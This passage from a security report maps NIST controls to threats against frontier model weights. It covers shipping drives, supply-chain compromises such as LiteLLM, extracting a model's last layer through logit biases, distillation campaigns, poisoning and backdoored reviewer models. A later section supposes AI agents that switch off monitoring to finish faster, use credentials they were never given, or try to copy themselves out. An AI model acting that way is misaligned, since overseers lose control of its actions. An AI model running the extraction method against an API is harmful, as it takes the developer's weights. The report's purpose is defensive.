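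Accelerators cost far more than drives, so giving up their warranty is harder to justify. Returning one may be acceptable if the vendor's volatility statement shows that nothing on the board can retain weights, or if staff can remove or purge the parts that might. The developer also has to check any diagnostic files it sends with a faulty accelerator, because a copy of the chip's memory from the crash could contain weights.

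### Carrying weights between sites

A developer deliberately sends out some drives with weights on them, to make transfers too large for a weight enclave's cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" on these trips, but their draft has no section on the MP family, so the developer has to work out the safeguards itself, mostly by filling in MP-5.

A courier who carries one 8 TB drive on a ten-hour journey moves data at an average of 1.8 gigabits a second, far more than any of the caps described earlier would allow. Each trip that carries weights therefore needs the same approvals as any other full copy.

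The developer should encrypt each shipment with a single-use key and send the key separately after the drive arrives. If the drive goes missing, the developer can destroy every copy of the key, which amounts to a remote cryptographic erase. Two couriers can carry the drive in a tamper-evident case. Staff at the destination check the seal, the serial number and a signed hash of the contents before they connect the drive.

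For the most sensitive shipments, the developer can split the data over two drives that travel by different routes. One drive holds random bits R, as many as there are bits in the weights W, and the other holds

W ⊕ R

where ⊕ flips each bit of W wherever the matching bit of R is 1. Either drive alone reveals nothing about the weights, however powerful the thief's computers are. The method doubles the number of drives, and a thief who gets both can rebuild the model.

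Wiping a loaded drive on arrival to satisfy MP-6(3) would destroy the data being delivered, so the developer should specify that staff wipe the drive at the sending site before loading it. After the destination has copied the data, staff there purge the drive for another trip or destroy it.

### Physical controls behind the media rules

These rules depend on the physical and environmental protection (PE) family, since a locked safe offers little protection in a room anyone can enter. All three baselines require control of physical access (PE-3) and of equipment entering or leaving the building (PE-16). The high baseline adds separate access control for the spaces that hold the system (PE-3(1)) and monitoring of those spaces (PE-6(4)). It omits checks at the exits for data or equipment that someone is carrying out (PE-3(2)) and tracking of the location of equipment (PE-20).

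Thiergart and colleagues add stricter rules for the hardened areas that contain the developer's sensitive network. Only SenL-5 custodians may enter unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs a continuous escort. Each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorized person in.

Under those rules, replacing four failed drives a week takes a lot of scarce staff time. The developer could instead leave failed drives locked in their racks and remove them in batches. If 1 percent of drives fail each year, leaving the failed ones in place for five years would reduce total capacity by about 5 percent. Staff could then destroy them with the rest of the drives when the developer replaces the whole set, but they would have to track every failed drive in the inventory until then.

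## Checking suppliers of chips, software and data centers

A developer that guards its drives, keys and staff can still lose the weights through a product it bought. Other companies make the chips that decrypt the weights, the firmware that starts each machine and most of the software that runs on it. The supply chain risk management (SR) family covers how an organization chooses and checks its suppliers. It relies on the system and services acquisition (SA) family, which covers purchase contracts and outside developers.

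### What the high baseline asks of a buyer

As of release 5.2.0, the catalog has 27 SR entries, 14 of which are in the high baseline. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161; Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the guide to applying them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues follows that guide closely and adds five entries, one of which, SR-13, appears only in SP 800-161.

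| Entry | Baselines | What it requires | What the SL5 draft does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-2, plan | All three | A plan for supply chain risks, kept confidential | – |
| SR-6, assessment | Moderate, high | Reviews of suppliers at a chosen frequency | Makes them continuous |
| SR-8, notification | All three | Agreements on reporting compromises | – |
| SR-9 and SR-9(1), tamper protection | High | A program that covers the whole life cycle | Applies it to accelerators from the design stage |
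| SR-10, inspection | All three | Checks of chosen components for tampering | Names X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests |
| SR-11, authenticity | All three | Measures against counterfeits | Calls for lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers |
| SR-12, disposal | All three | Chosen methods for disposing of components, tools and documents | – |
| SA-4, contracts | All three | Security requirements in purchase contracts | Lists features that accelerators must have |
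| SA-21, developer screening | High | Screening of chosen outside developers | Gives them the same sensitivity levels as staff |
| SR-3(1), diverse supply | None | Several sources for chosen components | Adds it |
| SR-3(3), flow-down | None | The same controls in subcontractors' contracts | Adds it |
| SR-5(2), prior assessment | None | Assessment before acceptance or update | Adds it, with sample tests of accelerators |
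| SA-20, custom development | None | In-house versions of chosen critical components | Adds it |
| SR-13, supplier inventory | Not in SP 800-53 | A list of direct suppliers, each with a criticality level | Adds it |
| SR-4, provenance | None | Records of where components and data came from | – |

The baseline's supply chain controls are loosely specified. SR-3 lets the organization choose its own controls, so a company could write "an annual questionnaire" and comply. SR-9 requires a tamper protection program but doesn't define one or include any parameters for the organization to set, so tamper-evident tape on shipping boxes might satisfy it. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* is stricter on one point, requiring cloud providers to document who has had custody of each device, including replacements, before the device enters the system. An AI developer should apply the same rule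 to accelerators that come back from repair.

### Rating suppliers by what they can reach

Under SR-13, the inventory records each direct supplier's contract, what the supplier provides, which system uses the product and how critical the supplier is. Boyens and colleagues base a supplier's criticality on the importance of the system and how heavily the organization depends on the supplier. RA-9, in the moderate and high baselines, requires the criticality analysis used for these ratings.

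For weights, the rating should depend mostly on whether the product can reach decrypted weights or switch off something that protects them. In the table, "critical" means it can. "High" means an attacker would also have to defeat another safeguard, and "moderate" means the product has no direct path to the weights.

| Supplier | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator maker | Critical | The chip holds decrypted weights, and few companies make a substitute |
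| Firmware supplier | Critical | Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary logs and allowlists miss it |
| Cloud or colocation host | Critical | Its staff can open the racks or control the machines |
| Maker of the device that caps outgoing data | Critical | A hidden way around the cap would let the weights leave quickly |
| Maker of other network equipment | High | It carries weights, but encryption can hide them |
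| Open-source packages inside the weight enclave | Critical | They run on machines that hold decrypted weights |
| Open-source packages elsewhere | High | They can steal logins or alter code on its way to the enclave |
| Contractors with access | Same as an employee in that role | The risk comes from the access, whoever pays the salary |
| Suppliers of outside models | High | Some model files can run code when a program loads them |
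| Suppliers of outside data | Moderate | Data can carry poisoned examples but has no direct path to the weights |

A volunteer who maintains one small software package used in the enclave therefore ranks above the company that supplies the developer's office software. A purchasing department that sorts suppliers by annual spending would reverse this order, and may omit the volunteer, who has no contract.

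A supplier's rating can change with the system's design. The host is rated critical for now, but its rating could drop to high if confidential computing reliably prevented its staff from accessing the weights.

### Assessment, contracts and deliveries

SR-6 requires the organization to review suppliers but gives no method. Boyens and colleagues provide an assessment template in which the buyer first sets the scope, then analyzes threats, vulnerabilities and impact, and finally chooses a response. They want the buyer to apply the same core criteria to every supplier, record where each piece of information came from, and finish the evaluation before awarding the contract. Their scoping questionnaire has been available as a fillable form since December 2025.

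A questionnaire mostly collects what a supplier is willing to disclose, so the developer should also ask critical suppliers for evidence, such as test results or a site visit. Under NIST's discussion of SR-6, a supplier review also covers foreign ownership or influence and the supplier's ability to assess its own suppliers.

The developer then has to write the findings into the contract as duties. It might require a data center host to report any break-in within 24 hours (SR-8), screen everyone who can enter the cage, and record each entry. SA-9, which is in all three baselines, covers outside services generally. No baseline includes SA-9(6), under which the customer controls the encryption keys, although it would protect weights better than most of the other terms.

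A developer's contract with its host doesn't bind the company that repairs the host's cooling system. SR-3(3) extends the contract's controls to subcontractors, and Boyens and colleagues recommend looking into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers as well. The high baseline omits SR-3(3), so a developer could meet the baseline by setting strict terms for the host without applying any to the host's subcontractors.

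Developer screening under SA-21 suits a firm that writes firmware to order, because the AI developer can ask for a list of everyone who will work on it. Open-source software has no such list, and a contributor may be known only by a username. The AI developer can't screen those people, so it has to check their code instead and screen the employees who bring it in.

SR-10 and SR-11 apply when hardware arrives. Boyens and colleagues recommend inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterward. NIST lists changes in packaging, specifications or factory location among the reasons for an extra inspection. A technician could tamper with a part during repair, and SR-11(2), which is in all three baselines, covers parts that are waiting for repair or have come back from it. SR-12 covers the disposal of tools and documents as well as drives, such as rack diagrams or a test rig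 that still holds signing keys.

### Attacks that came through suppliers

In the December 2022 PyTorch compromise mentioned earlier, the malicious package got in through a name clash. PyTorch kept the genuine package on its own server, but the attacker uploaded a package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software, and the usual installer took the public copy. Checking the package's hash against the project's own copy would have exposed the swap. SR-4(3), on validating that components are genuine, covers such a check but is in no baseline. SI-7(15), which is in the high baseline, could also have caught the swap if the developer had listed Python packages among the software to authenticate.

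LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs call models from many companies, was compromised twice in 2026. An advisory from Openwall (2026) traces the first compromise to an access token exposed through Trivy, a tool for finding unsafe software. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, the attack spread from Trivy on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March and to Telnyx, another package, on 27 March.

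One of the two malicious LiteLLM versions stole credentials as soon as someone installed it, even if no program used it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). PyPI quarantined the package within hours. The closest control is SR-5(2), assessment before an update, which the high baseline omits. The baseline does include CM-4(1), which would have served much the same purpose for a developer that treats package updates as changes to test in a separate environment. This protects credentials only if the test machine holds no real ones, because installing the package there would expose them.

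OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the damage at over 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines, but these figures deserve some caution because they come from an AI-written entry in an incident database. One victim, Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, is better documented. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have its data. Mercor declined to tell reporters whether the breach was connected to that claim or whether anyone had taken customers' data. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

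An AI developer could have banned LiteLLM from its own machines and still had data at risk through Mercor. None of the developer's internal controls would have caught the attack. SR-3(3) might have caught it if Mercor's contract had required Mercor to test updates, and SR-8 would at least have given the developer early notice.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the second compromise, in October, to May, when LiteLLM's company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key, and an attacker later used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker used stolen tokens both to push the malicious release and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire,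 2026), so the two approvals gave no protection against a single intruder.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes malware that ran through Python's startup hooks, stole credentials and could load more code remotely. The compromised version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, or roughly 400 times a minute, which suggests that automated systems did most of the installing. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins could reach.

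A supplier review under SR-6 would probably have missed a key that the supplier had forgotten. SR-5(2) would have been more likely to work, especially with a waiting period. A developer that waited one day before installing new versions would never have installed this one. SC-7(5), which is in the moderate and high baselines, would have limited the damage by blocking the malware's outgoing connections.

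States also attack through open-source packages. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon linked a surge in these attacks to a North Korean group. A developer should therefore consider that a malicious package may come from a state as well as from criminals trying to steal cloud accounts.

### Bills of materials, build provenance and model signing

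A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. SLSA, the specification that RAND calls for at SL4, grades how hard that statement is to forge. In model signing, a publisher computes a hash of each file in a model and signs the list of hashes.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
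|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | What the supplier says is in the program; with a signature, also who said so | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
| Build provenance | Which source and build system produced this file | Whether the source is malicious |
| Model signature | That the files haven't changed since the key's holder signed them | Whether the model has a backdoor, or the signer was honest |

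P-SSCRM's *800-161*, which maps the NIST guide to a framework for software suppliers, places provenance and bills of materials under SR-4. No part of SR-4 is in the high baseline, so a developer can meet the baseline without collecting either.

The two LiteLLM attacks show that the usefulness of build provenance depends on what the attacker controls. In March, the attacker used a stolen token to upload fake releases. A buyer that rejected files without provenance would have been safe if the genuine releases had carried it and the fakes had not. In October, the attacker controlled the repositories, so even accurate provenance would have traced the malware to LiteLLM's real source code.

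A bill of materials wouldn't have stopped either attack, since it would only have listed LiteLLM and its version. But afterward, a developer with a searchable list could have found every affected machine in minutes. NIST clarified its advice on these lists in November 2024. Boyens and colleagues warn against using them in place of vulnerability management or supplier assessments, and doubt that they help an organization that can't analyze and act on them.

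Model signing lets a developer check that an outside model is the one its publisher released. It also lets the developer's serving machines reject weights that the developer didn't sign. Verifying a signature doesn't test how the model behaves, so a model that someone poisoned before signing will pass.

### When there are only one or two chip makers

Very few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier training, so buyers can't easily dictate contract terms or follow SR-3(1) by diversifying their suppliers. This is a serious objection to applying the SR family to the most critical supplier in the table. Thiergart and colleagues partly concede this point, asking for diversity "where feasible" and for compensating measures where the market doesn't allow it.

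Diversity matters less here than the objection assumes, however. A second supplier keeps the service running if the first one fails, and it limits how many machines share a flaw. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose each of two chip designs has an independent 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that exposes them. A developer that runs the model on both designs is exposed if either is flawed:

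1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent

Using products from two suppliers protects the confidentiality of model weights only when a thief has to defeat both products, as with two encryptors in series. If each encryptor independently has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.05², or 0.25 percent. When a flaw in either product is enough to expose the weights, a lab is better off using one product.

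The buyer's weak bargaining position is harder to address. Thiergart and colleagues recommend asking for the hardware protections described earlier, such as memory isolation, before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Asking early is cheaper for the maker, and several developers asking for the same features have more influence than one. But such features take years to develop, and requests made now won't improve chips already installed. A small developer may have no say and will have to rely on what larger customers obtain.

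Sample testing needs less cooperation. Under SR-5(2), Thiergart and colleagues have the buyer test some accelerators before accepting the delivery, to confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a single chip can reveal that the maker left a feature out of the design. Tampering with a few chips is much harder to find, because the sample may miss them all. The chance that the sample includes a bad chip follows the same formula as the earlier chance that at least one employee accepts a bribe.

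The cluster described earlier has 12,500 hosts with eight accelerators each, or 100,000 chips. If 1 percent of the chips have been tampered with, testing 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only ten have been tampered with, the chance falls to 3 percent, and the buyer would have to test about 26,000 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Even then, the test has to be able to detect the tampering.

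The buyer can make a small number of bad chips less useful by randomizing how chips are delivered and installed. Boyens and colleagues suggest randomizing delivery times and routes, and data center staff can also assign chips to hosts at random. If they do this with the 100,000 chips, the chance that any two of the ten bad ones share a host is about 0.3 percent. Each bad chip would then have access to only a piece of the model, although ten pieces may still be valuable to an attacker.

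The government could also help secure chip manufacturing. The Trusted Foundry program accredits chip manufacturing for sensitive federal work, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when contracting for the government. They think it could suit some components. The program seems unlikely to supply frontier accelerators in large numbers.

None of these measures rules out a backdoor added at the factory, which Thiergart and colleagues warn could bypass every other security mechanism on the chip. A thief using one would still have to get the weights out of the building. A developer with no choice of accelerator can usually choose who makes the device that caps outgoing data, and should avoid buying it from the accelerator's maker. The thief would then have to compromise two companies' products to get the weights out quickly over the network.

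## Threats to weights that the catalog does not cover

The controls described so far deal with people who break in, take bribes or tamper with a product. Some threats to weights involve none of these. For example, a customer can train an imitation of a model on its answers, and a researcher can take a training method to a competitor without copying a file.

### Three kinds of gap

- An omitted control is in the catalog but not in the high baseline. The developer can add it by number. SC-7(10) on exfiltration and AC-3(2) on dual authorization are examples from earlier sections.
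- A control that is too general is in the high baseline, but a developer can satisfy it without addressing the AI threat. The developer has to fill in a blank, or write into its security plan how the control applies to AI.
- A missing control is one that NIST hasn't written. The developer has to design its own safeguard or accept the risk.

| Threat | Gap | Nearest entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
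| Recovering weights from answers | Too general | CM-7, all baselines | It restricts only the functions the developer lists |
| Distillation | Missing | AC-23, no baseline | Customers have permission to receive the answers |
| Signals leaking from hardware | Omitted | PE-19, no baseline | NIST wrote it for this kind of leak |
| Data left in shared accelerator memory | Too general | SC-4, moderate and high | The plan has to count accelerator memory as a shared resource |
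| Poisoned or backdoored inputs | Too general | SI-3, all baselines | The plan has to count poisoned data as malicious code |
| Theft of algorithmic know-how | Omitted | SC-38, no baseline | It covers careless disclosure as well as files |
| AI agents acting as insiders | Too general | AC-6, moderate and high | It covers programs, but the developer has to set limits for agents |
| Stolen weights that nobody can recall | Missing | IR-4, all baselines | Recovery repairs systems but can't restore secrecy |

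### Recovering weights from a model's answers

Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, so it carries some information about them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this information to recover the entire last layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary API for less than $20.

A language model first turns a prompt into a hidden state, which is a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

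scores = W × hidden state

A language model's final layer multiplies a hidden state of h numbers by a weight matrix W to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. The vocabulary is much larger than h; for example, LLaMA, an open model family from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and an h of at most 8,192. An attacker can find h by sending more than h random prompts and counting the independent lists of scores, because after the first h, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. A standard matrix calculation (singular value decomposition) then gives W itself, apart from an unknown h-by-h mixing matrix. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough to find h.

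Commercial APIs returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. With a large enough bias, the attacker could push any token into the top few, read its value and subtract the bias. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gave the full list of scores.

Carlini and colleagues found that the two models, ada and babbage, have hidden states of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden state, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance. Afterward, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

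The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it contains about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 percent of the total. A thief can't run the model with only that layer. Earlier methods recovered whole networks, but those networks were much smaller and simpler, and Carlini and colleagues explain that the methods don't scale to production language models. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on whether full extraction was possible, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

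The API changes show that an existing control, CM-7, can address this attack. CM-7 requires an organization to restrict the functions, ports, protocols and services it lists. A developer that lists only network ports complies, but its API may still reveal weights. Developers should add "log probabilities combined with user-set biases" to the list, and check what each new API option reveals before releasing it.

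### Training an imitation on the answers

In distillation, an attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones, without recovering any of the original weights. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns by three Chinese companies that together made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be very tight to stop such a campaign. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with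 those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, later named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Some of its details need caution, because its list of models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

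OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the reasoning that its models work through before answering, which OpenAI hides from users. The earliest activity dated from July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the model to get at the hidden reasoning, rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Attribution is generally the weakest part of these accounts, since the companies making the accusations compete with those they accuse and hold most of the evidence.

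Access control can't stop distillation because it only limits who may query a model and what they may receive, and a customer with permission to query the model may receive its answers. Each request is acceptable on its own, and the harm comes from training another model on millions of answers on someone else's computers. Better identity checks under IA-12, which is in the moderate and high baselines, would make fake accounts harder to open but wouldn't stop a genuine customer from reselling access or passing on the answers.

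*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the nonprofit MITRE for applying SP 800-53 to AI, has the same limit. It recommends mainly access, configuration and encryption controls against exposure of a model, but acknowledges that routine use may still expose information through authorized channels.

The control in the catalog that comes closest to covering distillation is AC-23, on data mining. It includes techniques such as limiting the number of database queries and reporting unusual ones, and a developer could interpret it broadly enough to apply to distillation. But AC-23 is meant to protect stored records from people who shouldn't be able to assemble them, while a distiller collects new answers that the service sells. A developer that added AC-23 could describe its monitoring under that control in its security plan, but it would still have no rule for telling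 a distiller from a heavy user.

Developers are therefore building their own defenses. Anthropic looks for coordinated behavior across accounts and shares its findings with other laboratories and cloud providers. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could work against careless distillers, but the agencies note that some distillers already check the quality of the data they collect. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why.

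Output caps don't help, because a busy public service can't operate under a strict one. If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each (an assumed figure), they would total 64 GB, about an eighth of the size of the earlier 0.5 TB example model.

### Signals and leftover data from hardware

A side-channel attack infers secrets from a machine's physical behavior, such as its power use, radio emissions, sound or timing. Many experts consider it infeasible to steal whole models this way, according to RAND, because the channels are slow and the weights are large. Encryption keys are a much easier target. At an illustrative one bit per second:

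256-bit key: 256 seconds, or about 4 minutes

0.5 TB of weights: 4 × 10¹² seconds, or about 127,000 years

A thief could combine the two methods, stealing an encrypted backup drive and then its key through a side channel.

No baseline includes PE-19, which requires protection against leaks through electromagnetic signals. The baselines also omit SC-31, which addresses covert channels, paths that malicious software uses to send data out unnoticed. RAND lists demonstrations in which software on an isolated computer sent data as ultrasound through the internal speaker or as radio waves from a disk cable.

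Thiergart and colleagues add PE-19(1), an enhancement that applies national emissions standards. They call for radio shielding around the rooms, filtered power lines, shielded racks for the machines that hold weights, and no wireless devices. They don't specify how much the shielding has to block. Shielding a whole data center is expensive, so a developer that isn't yet defending against leading states should probably protect its key-storage devices first.

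In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data that another had left in a shared GPU's memory. RAND notes that this data might include weights. SC-4, which is in the high baseline, prohibits unintended data transfers through shared resources. But a company might clear ordinary memory between users and forget the accelerators, so the security plan should name accelerator memory and require software to clear it between jobs.

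NIST excludes covert channels from SC-4, so clearing memory doesn't stop every leak between users of the same machine. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which an attacker sharing a server with a model found the sizes of all its hidden layers, which reveals the model's architecture but not its weights. Giving each machine to one trusted group of users at a time removes most of the other users who could attempt this, but leaves some hardware idle.

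### Poisoned data

An attacker can publish poisoned text or code in the hope that a developer will train a model on it, which may give the model a backdoor. RAND left poisoning off its list of attack vectors because it was less likely to be part of a weight theft. That was reasonable in 2024, but the case for including it has grown stronger because models now do security work. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attack on such a model could lead to theft of the weights. For example, a backdoored model that reviews code for a weight enclave might approve an attacker's program.

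SI-3 requires protection against malicious code at a system's entry and exit points. Most companies would meet it with antivirus software, which isn't designed to detect poisoned text. Thiergart and colleagues classify poisoned training data as malicious code, along with jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err). External data must stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening. People review all or a sample of what the software flags. The developer also records which version of the detector screened which data, so it can screen old data again when detection improves.

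Kressel and colleagues place data poisoning under other controls, including SI-4 on monitoring and SI-10 on input checking. None of these controls refers to training data, so the wording of the plan matters more than the choice of control.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available defenses are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. Human review doesn't scale. If screening software wrongly flags one in a thousand documents in a training set of 10 billion, checking those 10 million documents at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 people working for a year. An outside evaluator should therefore give credit for staging and screening but shouldn't treat the data as clean.

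### Know-how that needs no file

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines a separate RAND scale for them, Insight Security Levels 1 to 5, which covers the same five classes of attacker. An organization has to reach a suitable level for its weights before it adds the measures for insights. The two levels can differ, so a developer might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

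They report that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor two years behind that obtained every missing insight would need only an eighth as much computing power to catch up:

2^(24 ÷ 8) = 8

An insight may fit in a few sentences, so the caps that protect terabytes of weights do not protect it. It may be in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors. The people they consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting weaknesses in the developer's staffing and processes as highly feasible, even for the least capable attackers. Employees may also accidentally reveal an insight in a conversation or a conference talk.

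The high baseline protects the written part if the security plan names it. PS-6, which is in all three baselines, requires people to sign access agreements. SC-38, on operations security, comes closest to covering the rest. It requires an organization to work out what outsiders could learn from its activities and choose measures to protect that information. The high baseline omits SC-38, so a developer has to add it and choose measures that suit research.

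Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as their main measure, dividing information so that few people know the whole method. This conflicts with ordinary research more than weight security does, because researchers can't easily improve a method that hasn't been explained to them, whereas an engineer can fine-tune a model without being able to copy its weights. The measures at the top two levels include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Most developers will probably accept more risk to insights than to weights, and they should state that choice openly, because a high rating for weight security doesn't cover insights.

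### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent working inside a developer has some of an employee's access, and it may misuse that access without anyone outside directing it. For example, an agent told to finish a job quickly might treat this as permission to switch off a monitoring tool that slows the job.

A large developer may run many thousands of agents, so even rare misuse of credentials adds up. If agents used credentials they hadn't been given in a hypothetical 1 percent of the situations where they could, 1,000 such situations would produce about 10 incidents.

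The catalog's access controls apply to programs as well as people, so this gap is in the wording. An agent that misreads its instructions can't disable the monitoring system if its account lacks permission to change that system. The developer should write limits for agents into AC-6 (least privilege), CM-5 (who may make changes) and AU-9 (protection of logs).

The controls on people fit agents badly. PS-3 screens individuals, and an insider threat program looks for signs such as conflict with coworkers. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to screening is a test of whether it stays within its permissions, and the developer should repeat that test for each new model.

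Agents also undermine approval rules that depend on independent judgment. Suppose a model wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful requests. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both approve about 0.01 percent of them. Two copies of the model may make the same mistakes, however, so they could both approve close to 1 percent. A person should therefore give at least one approval for any action on weights.

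Thiergart and colleagues include models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems among the threats to weights. Their first draft has no measures specific to such models because they think defenses against states largely overlap with what is needed. This reasoning seems right for output caps and signed code, which work the same way whoever is trying to get the weights out. It is less convincing for monitoring, because the developer may be using the same model to watch for misuse.

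### Stolen weights stay stolen

IR-4, which is in all three baselines, requires the organization to be able to handle incidents through preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. After most break-ins, staff can remove the intruder, restore the data and change the passwords. If weights were stolen, the thief will still have a working model after these steps. RAND reports that a leading model has already leaked and could not be recovered at least once, and possibly twice, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

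Two controls outside the high baseline are relevant to this problem, but neither solves it. IR-9 covers information that ends up on the wrong system, but it relies on cleaning that system, which the developer can't do to a thief's computer. SI-20 covers planting identifying data so that an organization can tell whether someone has removed its information. Kressel and colleagues recommend it for models. It might help prove where a stolen copy came from, but it can't stop anyone from running that copy.

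Containment still helps while a theft is in progress. If a cap makes copying the useful part of a model take two years and the developer notices after six months, the thief has only a quarter of what is needed. Destroying the key also works if the thief has only an encrypted copy and not the key. Otherwise, the developer's response has to focus on limiting harm to others. The developer can fill in the blanks in IR-6, the control on reporting incidents, with the agencies that would have to prepare for misuse of the model and a deadline in hours. Its response plan should also include results from testing the model without its safeguards, so that those agencies know what to prepare for.

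### Testing the defenders' reply

Defenders of the catalog can argue that NIST deliberately made it technology-neutral, and that most thieves would steal weights the way they steal anything else. Kressel and colleagues partly support the first point. They found 100 existing NIST controls that AI affects, and matched the AI threats they studied to controls already in the catalog. But they also list a residual risk for each threat, so a match doesn't show that a control is sufficient.

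RAND's list of 38 attack vectors is one way to test the second point. For each category, the table lists some of the high-baseline controls and one notable gap.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Controls in the high baseline | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | SI-2, CM-7(5) | None in the wording, but unreported flaws have no patch |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | IA-2, IA-5, AC-6 | Too general: IA-2 accepts weak second factors |
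| Undermining the access control system | 4 | SC-12, SC-13 | Omitted: SC-28(3), key storage |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | AC-3, CM-6, CM-8 | Too general: the plan has to cover every copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | SI-2, SR-3, CM-7 | Missing: distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | SC-7, SC-8, PE-4 | Omitted: PE-19, leaking signals |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | PE-3, PE-6 | Missing: anything that would stop a military takeover |
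| Supply chain attacks | 3 | SR-3, SR-6 | Omitted: SR-5(2), assessment before updates |
| Human intelligence | 5 | PS-3, AC-5, AC-6 | Omitted: AC-3(2), dual authorization |

Of the 38 vectors, 33 would work against any company with secrets on its computers. Three of the five AI-specific vectors are ways of running malicious code: through flaws in machine learning software, through its supply chain, or through prompts that trick a model into executing code. Ordinary software controls apply to all three. The remaining two, extraction and distillation, derive a model from its answers. Since the other 36 vectors are essentially ordinary, the reply is well supported on this point.

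The count has limits as evidence. RAND set out to list ways of stealing weights, so it left out poisoning, theft of know-how and most misuse of APIs, the threats that the catalog fits worst. The count also doesn't measure how often attackers use each vector. Distillation is a single entry on the list, yet it is the one developers have publicly reported on the scale of millions of requests.

If most thieves will use ordinary routes, the controls for those routes that the high baseline omits matter more than any new control for AI. A developer with a limited budget should add dual authorization, exfiltration prevention and protected key storage before it spends heavily on shielding or on detecting poisoned data. Distillation is the exception for a company that sells access to its best model, because it is already happening and no control in the catalog would stop it.

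## Adapting the catalog to AI developers with overlays

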